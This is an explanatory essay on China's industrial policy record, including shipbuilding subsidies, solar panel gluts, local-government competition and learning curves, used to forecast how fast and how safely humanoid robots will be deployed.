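# What China's industrial policy record predicts about the deployment pace and safety of humanoid and embodied AI

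## How China backs an industry, and what is being forecast

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Its most visible form is the humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. China produced about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, roughly 90 percent of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. The Chinese government treats the field as a national priority and put it near the top of the new industries in its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030.

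China has run similar campaigns for ships, solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars, industrial robots, computer chips and high-speed trains. Economists call this industrial policy, meaning a government's use of subsidies, cheap credit, land, public purchases or rules to help chosen industries grow. If humanoid robots follow the same path, how fast will they spread, and how safe will they be?

### Production, shipment, deployment, autonomy

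The pace of deployment depends on whether one counts production, the number of robots factories finish, or shipments, the number delivered to buyers. Analysts often conflate the two. The MERICS researchers, for example, give 12,800 as a production figure, but one of their sources for it is a Bloomberg story about shipments. This matters little while firms sell what they make, but in a glut production can far exceed shipments.

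Far fewer humanoids are deployed in regular useful work than are shipped. Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou, bought a first humanoid for $30,000 and began renting out robots, according to *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026). For 3,000 yuan (about $443) a day, customers can hire one to draw a crowd at an exhibition or help with a marriage proposal. Ai's robot counts as a shipment and earns money, but it does none of the factory or household work that the government hopes for. Ai called today's machines "basically oversized toys". In factories, most humanoids are still in small trials on auxiliary tasks, and the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, says they are half as efficient as a human worker.

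Autonomous operation is a further step, because a robot can do useful work by replaying a fixed script or through teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026) describes a training centre in southern China where more than 100 humanoids stand in rows and a dozen people in headsets guide some of them. Such sessions can supply training data for later models. But a factory that needs one operator per robot saves no labour, so teleoperated work is weak evidence of how many robots a business will eventually want.

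By September 2026, the difficulty had shifted from building robots to using them. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, judged that the open issue was whether humanoids could work reliably and cheaply enough to justify mass production. Shipments could therefore meet forecasts even if the robots do less autonomous work than predicted. Useful measures of safety are how often the machines fail or hurt people, and whether regulators impose binding tests before wide use or only after a serious accident.

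### From a plan to a crowd of firms

Support begins with the central government's choice of sectors. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, reviewed Chinese policy documents from 2006 onwards and found that officials sort industries by maturity. A "future industry" is a strategic high-tech field without a mature market, such as humanoid robots, quantum computers or gene editing. Once its products are commercially viable, officials reclassify it as an "emerging industry". Older industries such as textiles then become its first big customers and use the new technology to upgrade. Ministries run programmes in which firms compete for state-controlled resources, including capital, land, energy and raw materials, and the winners get preferential access to several at once.

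Provinces and cities carry out the central government's choice of industries by offering support to firms. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) gives the fullest picture of this support. Fang, Li and Lu used large language models to sort 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and identified about 770,000 as industrial policies. Subsidies appear in 41 percent of these, so adding up subsidy money alone misses more than half of the policies. Local governments also offer cheap land, tax relief, loans, help with hiring and public purchases. Many run government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured sectors, often with private co-investors.

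The mix of policy tools changes as an industry ages. Cities start with subsidies, land, investment funds and government procurement, which bring firms in and create a first customer. Later they shift towards research, skilled labour, supplier clusters and consumer subsidies. Fang and his co-authors point out that this change matters because procurement requires officials to pick the winners, whereas consumer subsidies leave the choice to buyers. Humanoids are at the early stage, as the national programme of June 2026 shows. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reported that the programme requires local governments and state-owned firms to test and deploy the robots within the year.

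These tools do bring in firms. In the data that Fang and colleagues assembled, more new companies registered in a city's favoured industries, and subsidies, labour policies, cheap land and industrial promotion had the strongest association with entry. The link with productivity was much weaker. Gains were positive but short-lived, and the tools that most directly encourage new firms went together with lower productivity, possibly because weaker companies came in and took resources from better ones. The economists describe all this as correlation. They did not separate the effect of a policy from officials' habit of backing industries that were about to grow anyway, and entry did tend to rise a year before the policy appeared. (For shipbuilding, economists have measured the effects of subsidies more directly.)

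### Why officials copy each other and protect weak firms

A national planner would want a few cities to specialise in robots and the rest to do something else. But superiors judge local officials against their peers as well as on absolute results, as Yanmei Xie explains in RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025), and a mayor who ignores the currently favoured sector takes a personal risk.

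Fang and colleagues found in the documents that cities tend to back the industries their province backs, and do so more closely where more cities compete within the province. Cities follow less closely where the local leader shares a hometown, college or former workplace with provincial leaders, presumably because those ties give the city some freedom. There was little sign before 2013 that cities followed the central government's choices directly, but the link became clear afterwards, as Beijing recentralised power. When a mayor or party secretary moves to a new city, that city becomes more likely to support the industries of the official's previous city.

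Local governments also have a financial reason to support manufacturing. They lost their main source of growth and revenue when the property market fell, and an article in China Leadership Monitor describes this support as their chief way to make up for the loss.

Cities that are late to copy others in supporting an industry get worse results. The economists ranked cities by when each first supported a given industry. Firms in the early cities gained revenue and profit, while firms in the late ones gained less or even lost. Late cities more often picked industries in which they had no particular strength, and they relied on simple tools such as subsidies and land. Inexperience may be part of the reason. Another is that the market may already be full after so many other cities have built factory parks.

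The same incentives keep weak firms open. A struggling factory still provides jobs and some tax revenue. Closing it hurts its city, while the benefit of less excess supply goes to producers across the country. Local governments therefore shield their own firms from outside competitors, and cities whose industrial policies resemble their neighbours' also do a larger share of their trade internally. The Party journal *Qiushi* blamed poor bankruptcy procedures and local interference for a growing number of zombie firms, companies that keep operating although they are no longer viable, in an essay summarised by Trivium China's *Qiushi article on involution and overcapacity hints at policy response* (2025).

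### Glut, price war and the call for consolidation

Overcapacity means factories can make far more than buyers will take at a price that covers cost. Involution (*neijuan* in Chinese) is the intense competition that follows, in which firms cut prices and margins without anyone gaining. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised the English word in the 1960s in studies of Javanese farming (Arab News, *What is 'involution', China's race-to-the-bottom competition trend?*). Official English translations of *neijuan* now use "rat-race competition".

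Ju (2025) argues in *Qiushi* that price wars lower quality. Firms with near-identical products sell at or below cost, then cut necessary production expenses, and the product gets worse. They also squeeze suppliers. According to media figures Ju cites, some electric-car makers take more than 170 days on average to pay, and a few take over 240. Ju offers the motorcycle industry as a warning. More than twenty years ago, Chinese makers undercut one another in Southeast Asia until quality suffered, and their market share collapsed. Ju was arguing for a government campaign and gives no numbers for the motorcycle story, so it illustrates the mechanism without proving it. Still, this is a plausible route from industrial policy to unsafe products, because testing is one of the costs a firm can cut without customers noticing at first.

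At this point the central government steps in. In 2024 it asked industries to discipline themselves, and by 2025 it was calling for "comprehensive rectification" of firms and local governments, according to China Leadership Monitor. In August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, warned provinces against a "follow-the-crowd" approach to AI, Fortune reported. In September 2026 the NDRC and the market regulator set out how to calculate a product's cost, so that inspectors could tell when a firm was selling below cost. An NDRC official said at the time that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026).

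When such campaigns work, they work slowly. In the policy documents from 2000 to 2022, restrictive policies were associated with fewer new firms after about two years. Xie expects any relief from the current campaign to be brief because the central government can suppress excess capacity in one industry or push it into another, but leaves in place the rivalry between local governments that produces it. The timing does look different this time, since the NDRC warned publicly about overcrowding among humanoid makers in November 2025, when the industry was still tiny.

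Chinese officials accept the word "involution" but dispute the foreign use of "overcapacity". The Ministry of Commerce sets out the fullest version of their case in *China's Position on the So-called Excess Capacity Issue* (2026). It argues that no major international organisation has an official definition of excess capacity, that a large trade surplus does not prove it, and that there is "no necessary connection" between subsidies and surplus factories. It also reports that Chinese industry used 74.4 percent of its capacity in 2025, close to the 75.7 percent it cites for American manufacturing.

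The ministry is right that exports alone don't show overcapacity, and that surplus capacity comes and goes in every market economy. The utilisation figure is weaker evidence, because an average over all industry can hide a glut in one sector, and the ministry itself says that rates differ widely between sectors. A factory can also run at full capacity and sell at a loss, and the price rules of September 2026 exist because some firms do sell below cost. Chinese economists also disagree with the ministry about subsidies. *Main Characteristics, Formation Mechanisms, and Solutions for China's "Involutionary" Competition* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) lists subsidy-based industrial policy among the causes of involution. Li Wei, in CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, names weak domestic demand as the main cause. That explanation fits cars better than humanoids,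 whose problem so far is that few buyers have a use for them.

### How cost falls with output

A glut is bad for producers, but it can be good for the spread of a technology, because high output tends to bring costs down. The usual way to describe this is the learning curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936:

P = P0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here P0 is the cost of one unit when the industry has made Q0 units in total, P is the cost once the total reaches Q, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, which is the percentage drop per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20 percent.

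Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that a humanoid pays off at 160,000 yuan, the equivalent of two years of a worker's wages. The middle of the range that MERICS gives for China is 400,000 yuan. If the cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles (a 20 percent learning rate), output has to grow sixteenfold to bring the cost down to 163,840 yuan. At a 10 percent learning rate, output has to grow more than four-hundredfold to reach the same cost. Forecasts are therefore very sensitive to small errors in the learning rate.

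Analysts usually observe prices, and in a price war prices fall faster than costs, partly at the expense of suppliers and of the governments that pay the subsidies. A curve fitted to these prices therefore overstates the speed of learning. Humanoids also share batteries, sensors and other parts with electric cars. Car makers have already produced many of these parts by the million, which leaves less to gain from further doublings of production. Most importantly, the formula covers only cost. Guotai's threshold is for a robot that replaces a worker. If a robot does half the work, it saves half the wage, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 80,000 yuan.

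### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. The forecaster starts from the typical outcome of those cases and the spread around it, then adjusts for how the new case differs. Psychologists and planners developed the method because people who reason from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. Relying on a single favorable precedent defeats the purpose. For example, Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the robot maker Unitree, has said that "robotics is where EVs were a decade ago", and a forecast based on electric cars alone would have Chinese humanoids dominating the world market in the mid-2030s.

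This method's main weakness is that it over-represents famous successes. People write about Chinese solar panels and electric cars because those industries became enormous, while there are fewer articles and less data about sectors that received the same support and failed to grow. Fang and colleagues partly correct for this because their documents cover every industry that governments backed. Across those industries, they found many new firms and a mixed record on productivity. A forecaster who looks only at the celebrated sectors will expect humanoids to spread too fast. The same bias may make safety forecasts too pessimistic, because fatal crashes and battery fires also make a sector famous.

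Cities tend to target industries in which they are already relatively strong, and *PRC Industrial Policies Postdate Rather Than Lead Economic Activity* argues that government plans have followed growth more than they have caused it. Where that is true, state support gets credit for a boom that had already begun. Including slower sectors such as chips and high-end industrial robots helps balance the sample, but it is still small, at about eight industries.

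Humanoids also differ from nearly all of these sectors because it is still unclear whether they will be useful products. Solar panels, ships and electric cars provided things buyers already paid for, such as electricity, freight and transport, and the open question was whether Chinese firms could supply them well and cheaply. Even a complete record of past sectors would therefore leave out the largest uncertainty about how fast humanoids will spread.

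## Shipbuilding: what the subsidies did and what they cost

Shipbuilding is the case where economists have gone furthest in estimating what would have happened without state support. Around 2000, China made less than 10 percent of the world's ships. The Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the government set output goals for 2010 and 2015, both of which shipyards met several years early.

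Support took three forms. Entry subsidies (cheap coastal land and quick licences) lowered the cost of opening a yard. Investment subsidies (low-interest loans and tax breaks on equipment) lowered the cost of expanding one. Production subsidies (cheap steel, export credits and loans to ship buyers) lowered the cost of each ship.

### Working out a hidden subsidy

Governments rarely publish the full value of such support, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred it from shipyards' behavior. They combined quarterly orders at individual yards from 1998 to early 2014 with the financial accounts of Chinese yards. Their data cover 266 yards in China, 108 in Japan and 46 in South Korea, which together build over 90 percent of the world's ships.

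The same economists give a simplified version of the method in *Industrial Policy* (2024). Suppose a yard sells ships at price P, and building q ships costs c1·q + c2·q². The yard keeps building until one more ship would cost as much as it sells for, which gives

q = (P − c1) / 2c2

If the government pays s per ship, output rises to

q = (P − c1 + s) / 2c2

The economists use data from before 2006 to estimate c1 and c2, then predict how many ships an unsubsidised yard would build at later prices. The difference between the actual and predicted numbers of ships, multiplied by 2c2, is the subsidy per ship. With invented numbers, if P is 30 million yuan, c1 is 10 million and 2c2 is 2 million, an unsubsidised yard should build ten ships. If the yard builds thirteen, the implied subsidy is 6 million yuan a ship.

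The full model applies this reasoning to decisions to open, expand or close a yard. It estimates that Chinese yards' costs dropped abruptly in 2006, by an amount equal to 14 to 18 percent of the price of a ship. Barwick and colleagues found no such drop in Japan or South Korea. The Chinese drop also appears when they look only at yards that existed before 2001, and when they look only at a small type of bulk carrier that hardly changed in those years. These results make better technology a less likely explanation.

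Subsidies also covered 27 percent of the cost of investment from 2006 to 2008 and 46 percent from 2009 on. During the boom, they covered 51 to 64 percent of the cost of opening a yard, depending on the province. Subsidies from 2006 to 2013 totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half the industry's revenue. Subsidies for opening yards made up 431 billion yuan of that.

That largest item is also the least certain. The economists lacked firm-level data on entry and investment outside China, so they estimated it by comparing Chinese yards before and after the policy. Their model also assumes that founders' expectations are right on average, so excessive optimism during the shipping boom of 2006 to 2008 would look like the effect of a subsidy. But the timing favours the subsidy explanation. Zhejiang province adopted shipbuilding as a pillar industry in 2004, ahead of the national plan,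 and its wave of new yards peaked earlier than the rest of the country's.

### What the money changed

Barwick and colleagues then ran the model with and without the subsidies. With them, 143 yards opened in China from 2006 to 2013, investment was 80 billion yuan, and China took 42 percent of the world market. Without them, the model gives 64 new yards, 33 billion yuan of investment and a 29 percent market share.

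Only 30 percent of China's extra output added to the number of ships in the world. The other 70 percent replaced ships that rivals would have built, and cut South Korea's market share from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20. China already makes most of the world's humanoids, so its humanoid makers have much less room to grow by taking sales from foreign rivals and will mostly have to sell extra output to new buyers.

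Ship prices fell as well. From 2009 bulk carriers were 16.8 percent cheaper than they would have been without the subsidies, tankers 14.8 percent and container ships 4.2 percent. Prices fell because supply grew. The economists found no learning by doing, either within yards or across the industry, and costs tended to rise with past production. Humanoids are a less mature product than bulk carriers and tankers, so their makers should have more to learn, but the ship case shows that prices in a subsidised industry can fall a long way without any learning.

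Prices provide indirect evidence suggesting that buyers saw no large gap in quality between Chinese and Korean ships of the same kind. Ship type, size and date explain 93 percent of the variation in bulk carrier prices and 94 percent for tankers, and the builder's country and age add little. The evidence is weaker for container ships, where the same factors explain 75 percent. China's growth was also concentrated in the simplest ships.

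When the financial crisis hit in 2008, orders collapsed but the new yards remained. Without the subsidies, output relative to capital would have been 19 percent higher during the slump of 2009 to 2013. The number of active yards in China fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Economists call this a shakeout, the phase in which many firms in a crowded industry close or are bought. It took more than ten years, compared with about three for the rush to open yards.

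The economists extended the simulation to 2050 to judge whether the money was well spent. Chinese yards earn 1,085 billion yuan in lifetime profit with the subsidies and 950 billion without them, a gain of 135 billion. Support totals 770 billion, more than the earlier figure because the simulation continues production and investment subsidies after 2013. Each dollar spent therefore returned about 18 cents in profit, or 24 cents counting the benefit to Chinese shipowners. Most of the gain from cheaper ships went to foreign owners.

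### Why paying for new yards worked worst

The model can also simulate each kind of subsidy alone. The last column of the table gives the share of each subsidy that went to yards with above-median efficiency.

| Subsidy | Added profit per yuan spent | Added revenue per yuan spent | Share to more efficient yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment only | 0.74 | 1.53 | 68% |
| Production only | 0.50 | 1.53 | 82% |
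| Entry only | 0.32 | 0.66 | 49% |
| All three together | 0.18 | 0.72 | – |

Production and investment subsidies grow with what a yard builds or buys, so most of the money goes to large, efficient firms. It also helps them cut costs further, since a yard with more equipment and a longer order book builds each ship more cheaply. Entry subsidies reward opening a yard, so they attract founders who would otherwise have judged the business unprofitable. Yards that opened during the campaign were idle more often than older ones (74 percent against 56 percent) and less likely to invest. Combining the three subsidies did worse than using any one alone because production and investment money kept the weak new yards in business.

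The revenue figures help explain why officials liked the programme even though it lost money for the country. Each yuan of production or investment support brought in about one and a half yuan of revenue, and local officials' promotions often depend on output and revenue targets.

The timing of the subsidies also reduced their return. Governments spent 90 percent of the money during the boom, when yards were already close to full capacity and expansion was expensive. In the simulation, the same budget for production and investment subsidies returns 38 percent in the boom and 70 percent in the slump, when idle docks are cheap to bring back into use and fewer weak firms are operating.

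In 2009, after the crash, the government stopped approving new yards. In 2014 it published a "White List" of sixty yards with priority for subsidies and bank loans. Supporting the 56 most profitable yards from 2014 would have returned 71 percent of the cost in profits, against 37 percent for supporting every yard. But only 31 of those 56 were on the government's list, which leaned towards state-owned firms, so the actual list presumably returned less than 71 percent. Even the best design the economists tried, an eight-year subsidy for the fifty most profitable yards, returned only 75 percent.

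The shipbuilding model gives a causal explanation for the link between entry support and low productivity, which Fang and colleagues could show only as a correlation. Cities are now using the same tools for humanoids. Public purchases of robots work more like a production subsidy than like entry support, as long as officials buy from the better makers.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Shipbuilding is unusually volatile, and its technology was old. Broader studies show whether the low returns are peculiar to it.

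*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. It also estimates that industrial policy moves capital and workers away from the firms that would use them best, which lowers total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 1.2 percent. Subsidies tend to cause too much production, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production back. The productivity estimate covers misallocation, so it would not capture gains from a new industry that come years later.

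*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines whether subsidies go to productive firms. Chinese law has required listed companies to disclose the direct subsidies they receive since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The paper sorts these subsidies into seven types by stated purpose and compares them with estimates of each firm's productivity. Subsidies went to larger but less productive firms, and productivity growth afterwards was lower. Even subsidies labelled as support for research or new equipment brought no measurable improvement in productivity.

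Employment rose in the year of a subsidy but tended to fall the year after, perhaps because firms hired people temporarily to qualify. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, the three economists add that firms increasingly hire specialist agents to find and apply for subsidies, so managers may not know what a payment was meant to achieve.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. It leaves out cheap loans and land, and it covers only listed companies, which are mostly mature, so a start-up making robot joints would not appear in it. Some of the money was never meant to raise productivity. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* describes a state that uses the same tools to maintain employment and social stability.

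Research on credit gives a more favourable picture. VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* reports that cheap loans go disproportionately to sectors with high markups, where firms charge well above cost and produce too little. Expanding those sectors can make the economy more efficient, but the loans also increased the number of zombie firms.

China spends far more on industrial policy than other large economies do. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) compared it with seven others, including the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea. It estimated Chinese spending at 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019, or more than $248 billion, according to passages quoted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group. That was over twice the share in South Korea, the next highest, and more than twice the American total in dollars. The exact figure depends heavily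 on assumptions, and Kennedy later changed some of them and arrived at about 4.9 percent, or $700 billion, as The Wire China reported. China's rank is probably more reliable than any single estimate of its spending.

### How much the subsidies explain

The shipbuilding programme may have been worthwhile for the Chinese government despite low profits, because the government may have had other goals. Barwick and colleagues tested several. They calculate that the subsidies, by enlarging the world fleet, cut freight rates for bulk carriers by about 6 percent and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, compared with average support of $11.3 billion a year. That calculation is rough, and a country's benefit from extra trade is much smaller than the value of the goods traded.

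The subsidies may also have helped China's navy. Thirteen state-owned yards build both commercial and military ships, and their deliveries of both rose several-fold between 2006 and 2013, which the economists treat as suggestive evidence of a military benefit. They found little sign that China had permanently driven out rivals, since the Japanese and Korean yards that closed accounted for only 1.6 percent of world production.

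China has kept its market position, however. It delivered 54 percent of the world's tonnage in 2022, and its share of new container ships rose from 23 percent in 2006–2010 to 45 percent in 2018–2022. The economists could not test whether Chinese yards learned by building the most advanced ships, because the yards had received few orders for them by 2013. If the early subsidies helped yards move up to these ships, the estimated return of 18 percent is too low. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2026, argues that the policy is now deepening other countries' dependence on Chinese supply chains, a gain for Beijing that company profits would not show.

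Critics doubt that subsidies deserve any credit for China's industrial success. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that industrial policy has hindered that success and counts many more failures than winners in aircraft and semiconductors. These critics mostly credit competition, deep supply chains and a large skilled workforce. Defenders of industrial policy partly agree. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) credits targeted policy with building a first market for electric cars and batteries, but also cites the growing supply of engineers from Chinese universities.

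China's share of the shipbuilding market rose from 14 percent in 2003 to 42 percent over 2006 to 2013. In the shipbuilding model, its share would have been 29 percent without subsidies. By this rough division, subsidies account for a little under half of the increase (13 of 28 points), with market forces and any support from before 2006 accounting for the rest.

In other countries, too, subsidies alone were not enough to make shipyards competitive. Japan and South Korea both became leading shipbuilders with heavy state support. Europe also subsidised its yards heavily, but its share of the world market fell from 75 percent in 1949 to 48 percent in 1970. The United States paid 30 to 50 percent of its yards' construction costs until the 1980s, but they were never competitive outside the two world wars.

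## Solar panels and wind turbines: falling prices, gluts and quality

In shipbuilding, prices fell because subsidies added supply. Solar panel prices fell much further, and a large part of the drop came from firms learning to make panels more cheaply. The solar industry has also had two gluts, one from 2011 to 2013 and a larger one that was still unresolved in late 2026.

### An export industry and its first crash

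From 2007 Chinese cities offered solar firms subsidies, tax breaks, cheap land and cash investments. Wuxi backed a company called Suntech, and Xinyu backed LDK Solar. These firms sold most of their panels abroad, especially in Europe, where governments paid a premium for solar power. China made 14 percent of the world's solar cells, the part of a panel that turns light into electricity, in 2006 and 60 percent in 2013, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020). (ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington.)

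Then foreign demand weakened. European governments cut their solar subsidies after the financial crisis, and the United States and the European Union raised tariffs on Chinese panels. Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds, and its main subsidiary in Wuxi went into bankruptcy in March 2013. Another Chinese solar company bought the plant and kept it running, so the bankruptcy did little to reduce capacity.

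Losses were heavier in polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. Jenny Chase, head solar analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, told Shi Weijun of CKGSB Knowledge that hundreds of Chinese companies tried to make it between 2006 and 2012. The vast majority went bankrupt. Two of the survivors, Tongwei and Daqo, are now among the world's four largest producers.

### Subsidies for buyers, and their withdrawal

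The central government responded to the crash by building a home market. In 2011 it introduced a national feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity, and from 2013 it set the rate by how sunny a region was. In 2017 China installed 53 gigawatts (GW), more than half the world total. By then the fund that paid the tariff had a deficit of about 100 billion yuan.

On 31 May 2018, with almost no warning, three central agencies stopped approving new subsidised solar farms, capped subsidies for smaller installations and lowered the feed-in tariff. Installations fell to 44 GW that year and 30 GW in 2019. Panel prices fell too, which helped exporters find new customers abroad. From 2021 the central government stopped paying the feed-in tariff for most new projects because solar could compete with coal without it.

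Solar is therefore a rare case in which the government withdrew its main support for buyers and the industry kept growing, because panels had become cheap enough to sell without it. Humanoid makers cannot count on the same outcome until their robots save buyers money.

### What the city subsidies achieved

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, measured how much of solar's growth came from local subsidies. They read every solar policy in a database of Chinese laws and kept those that specified an amount of money, such as Guilin's payment of 10,000 yuan to firms that earned provincial certification for a research centre. This left 78 city-level policies from 2007 to 2020. Of these, 61 subsidised demand (the installation of panels), 27 subsidised production and 12 subsidised innovation, with some subsidising more than one. They also tracked 1,718 panel makers and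 added up their patents, revenue, capacity and exports by city.

By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted a subsidy. Simply comparing them with the others would be misleading, because cities with a promising solar industry may be quicker to subsidise it. The economists therefore grouped the subsidising cities by starting year. For each group they built a comparison from cities that never subsidised solar, weighted so that their average had followed the same trend before the policy. The effect of the subsidy is then

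effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where T is the average outcome in the subsidising cities and C is the weighted average in the comparison cities. Economists call this synthetic difference-in-differences.

Patenting by solar firms rose by about 64 percent, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in the average city, and the effect lasted at least thirteen years. The number of solar firms rose by about a fifth and their revenue rose far more, so the average firm also grew.

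The effects depended heavily on what the city paid for. The estimates below are on a roughly logarithmic scale, where 0.5 means a rise of about 65 percent and 1.06 means the outcome nearly tripled.

| What the city subsidised | Patents | Number of solar firms | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Production | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
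| Innovation, always alongside production | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.50 |

Demand subsidies reduced local air pollution but did little for local manufacturers, because buyers could order panels from other cities. Production subsidies increased innovation even in cities that did not subsidize research, and many of the extra patents were for improvements to the production process. This fits learning by doing, which the shipbuilding study tested for but did not find.

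Chinese patents are fairly easy to obtain, so a jump in patenting could reflect little real innovation. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also counted citations of each patent from patent offices around the world and found effects of similar size. They found no effect on design patents, the least valuable kind.

To estimate the national effect, the economists built a model of Chinese cities in which firms decide whether to enter, how much to produce and whether to upgrade their technology. They chose subsidy levels that reproduced the measured local effects, then ran the model without subsidies. By this estimate, the subsidies account for 45 percent of the growth in innovation from 2004 to 2020, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that including the value of lower carbon emissions.

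The shipbuilding subsidies returned about 18 cents per dollar, but that figure counts only profits, while the solar figure includes cheaper energy for Chinese consumers. In a summary for VoxChina, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also suggest that solar did well partly because it was a young, high-tech industry with more room for learning than shipbuilding, and they warn that other sectors may not repeat its success. Humanoids seem closer to solar panels than to ships in how new the technology is and how much there is to learn.

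Knowledge also spread between cities. In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that a subsidy in one city was followed by about 45 percent more patents in adjacent ones. This weakens the criticism of cities that copy each other, at least while firms in an industry still have a lot to learn.

The study has limits that matter for robots. No city subsidised innovation without also subsidising production, so the finding that innovation subsidies give the best value comes from the model and has not been tested directly. The slides also mention mild differences in trends before the policies for some outcomes. The data end in 2020, so the $1.65 figure excludes losses from the current glut.

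The study also covers only China. ITIF argues that China's surge drove out foreign firms that were more innovative and slowed the development of solar technology. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues treat the effect on the rest of the world as an open question.

### Solar's learning rate

The price of a panel per watt fell 91 percent between 2004 and 2019, while installed capacity worldwide grew 173-fold. That growth amounts to about 7.4 doublings, or one every two years. A price that falls to 9 percent of its starting level over 7.4 doublings has fallen by about 28 percent each time:

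1 − 0.09^(1/7.4) ≈ 0.28

Estimates that use the whole record since the 1970s are usually lower, between 20 and 25 percent. The gap is partly due to a polysilicon shortage in the mid-2000s, which raised panel prices at the start of the shorter period and made the curve look steeper. At a 20 percent learning rate, the same 7.4 doublings would have cut the price by 81 percent, leaving panels about twice as expensive as they were in 2019.

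The best single estimate of solar's learning rate is 20 to 25 percent, but it is based on prices, so it overstates learning if it includes the years since 2023, when many firms have sold at a loss. Solar cells are also unusually suited to learning because they have no moving parts and factories make billions of nearly identical ones. A humanoid has dozens of joints and needs software that works in many settings, so 20 to 25 percent is probably too optimistic as a central estimate for robots.

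### The second glut

Polysilicon ran short again in 2021 and 2022, and its price rose above 300 yuan a kilogram. High profits drew new investors, and local governments again competed to host the factories. By the end of 2024, factories worldwide could make more than 1,100 GW of panels a year, according to the International Energy Agency, while buyers installed roughly 600 GW that year. Most of those factories were in China.

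Solar panel prices fell from nearly 2 yuan a watt in late 2022 to about 0.70 yuan two years later and have not recovered since. In July 2026, the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* reported that manufacturers had cut their quotes again and that some panels had dropped below 0.70 yuan a watt, or about 10 US cents (Kim, 2026).

The price collapse hurt the strongest firms as well as the weak ones. Tongwei, the largest polysilicon maker, lost 7.04 billion yuan in 2024. Twenty-five listed solar companies that had published forecasts for the first half of 2026 had combined losses of more than 10 billion yuan, according to *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* on the trade site PV Tech. *China's solar slump deepens* (Huang, 2026) reports three straight years of losses across much of the supply chain.

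### Trying to close factories

In July 2025 the central government called for an orderly phase-out of outdated capacity, and the largest polysilicon makers drew up a plan to buy out weaker rivals. Caixin Global (2025) reported that a temporary company would borrow from banks to buy surplus plants, might repay the loans from the industry's later profits, and would dissolve once prices and supply had stabilised. Banks were willing to lend because a collapse of the industry would leave them with more bad loans.

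The firms behind the plan reportedly wanted to shut about a third of China's polysilicon capacity. Polysilicon output had already dropped by 43.8 percent in the first half of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon producers to shut down one-third of production capacity, reports say*. Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025) attributes two thirds of the surplus to the four largest producers, Tongwei, GCL Technology, Daqo and Xinte. Buying out smaller, weaker rivals would therefore have left most of the surplus in place.

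The company finally launched in December 2025 with 3 billion yuan, less than half of what Tongwei alone had lost the year before. Summer Zhang, an analyst at the price-reporting agency OPIS, pointed out in pv magazine's *China's first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025) that the company's funding and governance and the size of the capacity cuts were still unsettled.

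A few weeks later, the market regulator summoned the leading producers and warned them not to coordinate capacity, sales volumes or prices, because that could create a monopoly, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026). The warning forbade the most direct way for firms to reduce supply, even though another part of the government was pressing them to do so.

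Higher polysilicon prices had also done little for panel makers. In the year to November 2025, polysilicon prices rose 38.9 percent on average and panel prices 2.3 percent. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 polysilicon had fallen again, to below the industry's average production cost. According to an AI-generated digest attached to that article, polysilicon sold for 30 to 32 yuan a kilogram in late July, and factories across the industry were running at 40 to 60 percent of capacity.

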